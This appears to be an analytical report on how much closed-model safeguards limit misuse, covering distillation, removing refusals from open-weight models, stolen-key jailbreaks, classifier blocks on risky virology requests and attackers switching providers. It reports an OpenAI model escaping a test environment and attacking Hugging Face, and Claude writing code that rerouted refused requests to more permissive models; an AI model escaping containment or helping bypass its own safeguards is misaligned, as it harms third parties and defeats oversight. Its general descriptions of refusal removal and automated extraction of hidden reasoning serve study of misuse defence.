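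Some developers have narrowed the gap through distillation, which means training their models on a closed model's answers. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. Anthropic's research suggests that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards, even if the copied conversations contain little about biology or hacking. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its model, but if it is right, preventing distillation also helps keep safeguards effective.

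### How hard is it to run a model without refusals?

Someone with the right skills can remove a model's refusals fairly easily, either by training it a little further or by erasing its refusal direction. Trim, a criminal, told his readers they could run GLM-5 without refusals on a rented server for $3 an hour. His claim may be unreliable, and the price covers only the server, but it suggests that money isn't the main obstacle to running a model of that size without refusals.

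The strongest open models are harder to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even if compressed to half a byte each. That is more than four times the memory of the server Trim recommended. An attacker could rent a bigger machine or use a hosted copy, but the host could keep records.

Trim's choices suggest that Claude offered something that models without safeguards didn't. He recommended the unrestricted GLM-5 for requests that Claude still refused, and his product used Claude for the work on critical vulnerabilities. Other criminals stole customers' keys to get Claude, and one tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version but failed. But stolen access also saves an attacker from buying computing power, so the popularity of stolen access doesn't prove that Claude was much more capable. Anthropic's cases also leave out attackers who chose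 an open model from the start.

Defenders also use open-weight models to avoid refusals. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to F5 Labs, Hugging Face analysed the attack with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because leading commercial services refused to process the malicious code.

### What safeguards on closed models still add

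Even where an open model is good enough, a closed model's safeguards make misuse less convenient. A fraudster who can use a chat window may not know how to rent a server and set up a model with its refusals removed. The sellers of Xanthorox chose jailbroken commercial models over an unrestricted open one, which suggests that running their own was less attractive. This protection is limited, though, because one skilled person could run an unrestricted model and sell access to thousands of unskilled customers.

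Using a hosted model also leaves records with the provider. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other AI companies and governments. If the researchers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider would have seen the request.

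The platform's operator returned within days under new identities. Attackers can also hide behind other people's accounts. The French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes hackers who pool accounts or automatically create disposable ones. A ban is therefore more likely to interrupt a determined attacker than to stop them, though the investigation may expose their plans and victims.

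Safeguards matter most where the potential harm is greatest and open models are still behind. Anthropic describes a researcher who was planning experiments to adapt highly dangerous bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on its stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates these models provided limited, mostly clerical help. It doesn't claim that the researcher, or the other scientists it describes, meant to cause harm.

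This is good evidence that the classifiers limited what Claude contributed, but weaker evidence that they limited the research, because a newer open-weight model might have helped more than Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5. Anthropic compares the help the researcher received with what its own stronger models could have given, but not with what the best open-weight model could have given.

The biology classifiers also let some worrying work through. A customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research would study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. It aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic concludes that it can't rely on classifiers alone in such cases and should limit help with advanced biology to vetted users.

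Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic reported involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it was a case of distillation. The models' stronger safeguards could explain this, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months the cases cover, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

### Refused attackers can try another provider

An attacker doesn't need an open-weight model if another company's closed model is easy to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which a refused attacker tries one model after another until they give up, get caught or find one that works. If *W* is the most that any other company's model would do for the attacker after a jailbreak, the most that one developer's safeguards can deny becomes

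*C* − max(*O*, *W*)

where max means the larger of the two. One developer's careful work may therefore achieve little while a competitor sells a similarly capable model with weak safeguards.

Some capable models have much weaker safeguards than others. In F5 Labs' August tests, Grok 4.5 had the lowest security score of any model, at 45.2, compared with 98.0 for Claude Fable 5. Their capability scores were much closer, at 53.8% and 59.9%. FAR.AI also found Grok 4.5 far cheaper to jailbreak.

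When Claude refused requests from the virologists' platform, its developer first rerouted them to a competitor's model, then began sending biology requests to more permissive models without trying Claude first. Claude wrote much of the rerouting code because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't say how good the other models' answers were, so it is unclear how much the researchers lost by switching.

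Attackers sometimes use several models for reasons other than getting around refusals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of their work, and one model may be better at video or code. Switching also carries some risk for the attacker, since each provider may notice the misuse. Companies can make detection more likely by sharing what they find, as Anthropic did with the virologists' platform.

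### How much misuse involves automated jailbreaking?

Nobody knows how many misusers run automated jailbreak tools and how many copy prompts or reword their requests. Many of the hackers in these cases used software that automated the hacking but not the search for jailbreaks. Guru and colleagues classify accounts by what the attackers did to their victims, so their classification doesn't show how the attackers got Claude to cooperate.

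The clearest example of automated search came from a company trying to copy Claude. The company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but it used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Jailbreak tools search in much the same way, although this company wanted training data rather than help with a crime.

Estimating how much harm safeguards have prevented is even harder. A count of bans or blocked requests shows how often safeguards acted, but not what would have happened without them. If 1,000 people are refused and 900 get the same help from another model, the refusals denied help to at most 100, and some of those would have failed or given up anyway. To measure the harm prevented, researchers would have to follow people after a refusal, and those who switch to an open-weight model they run privately are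 the hardest to follow.
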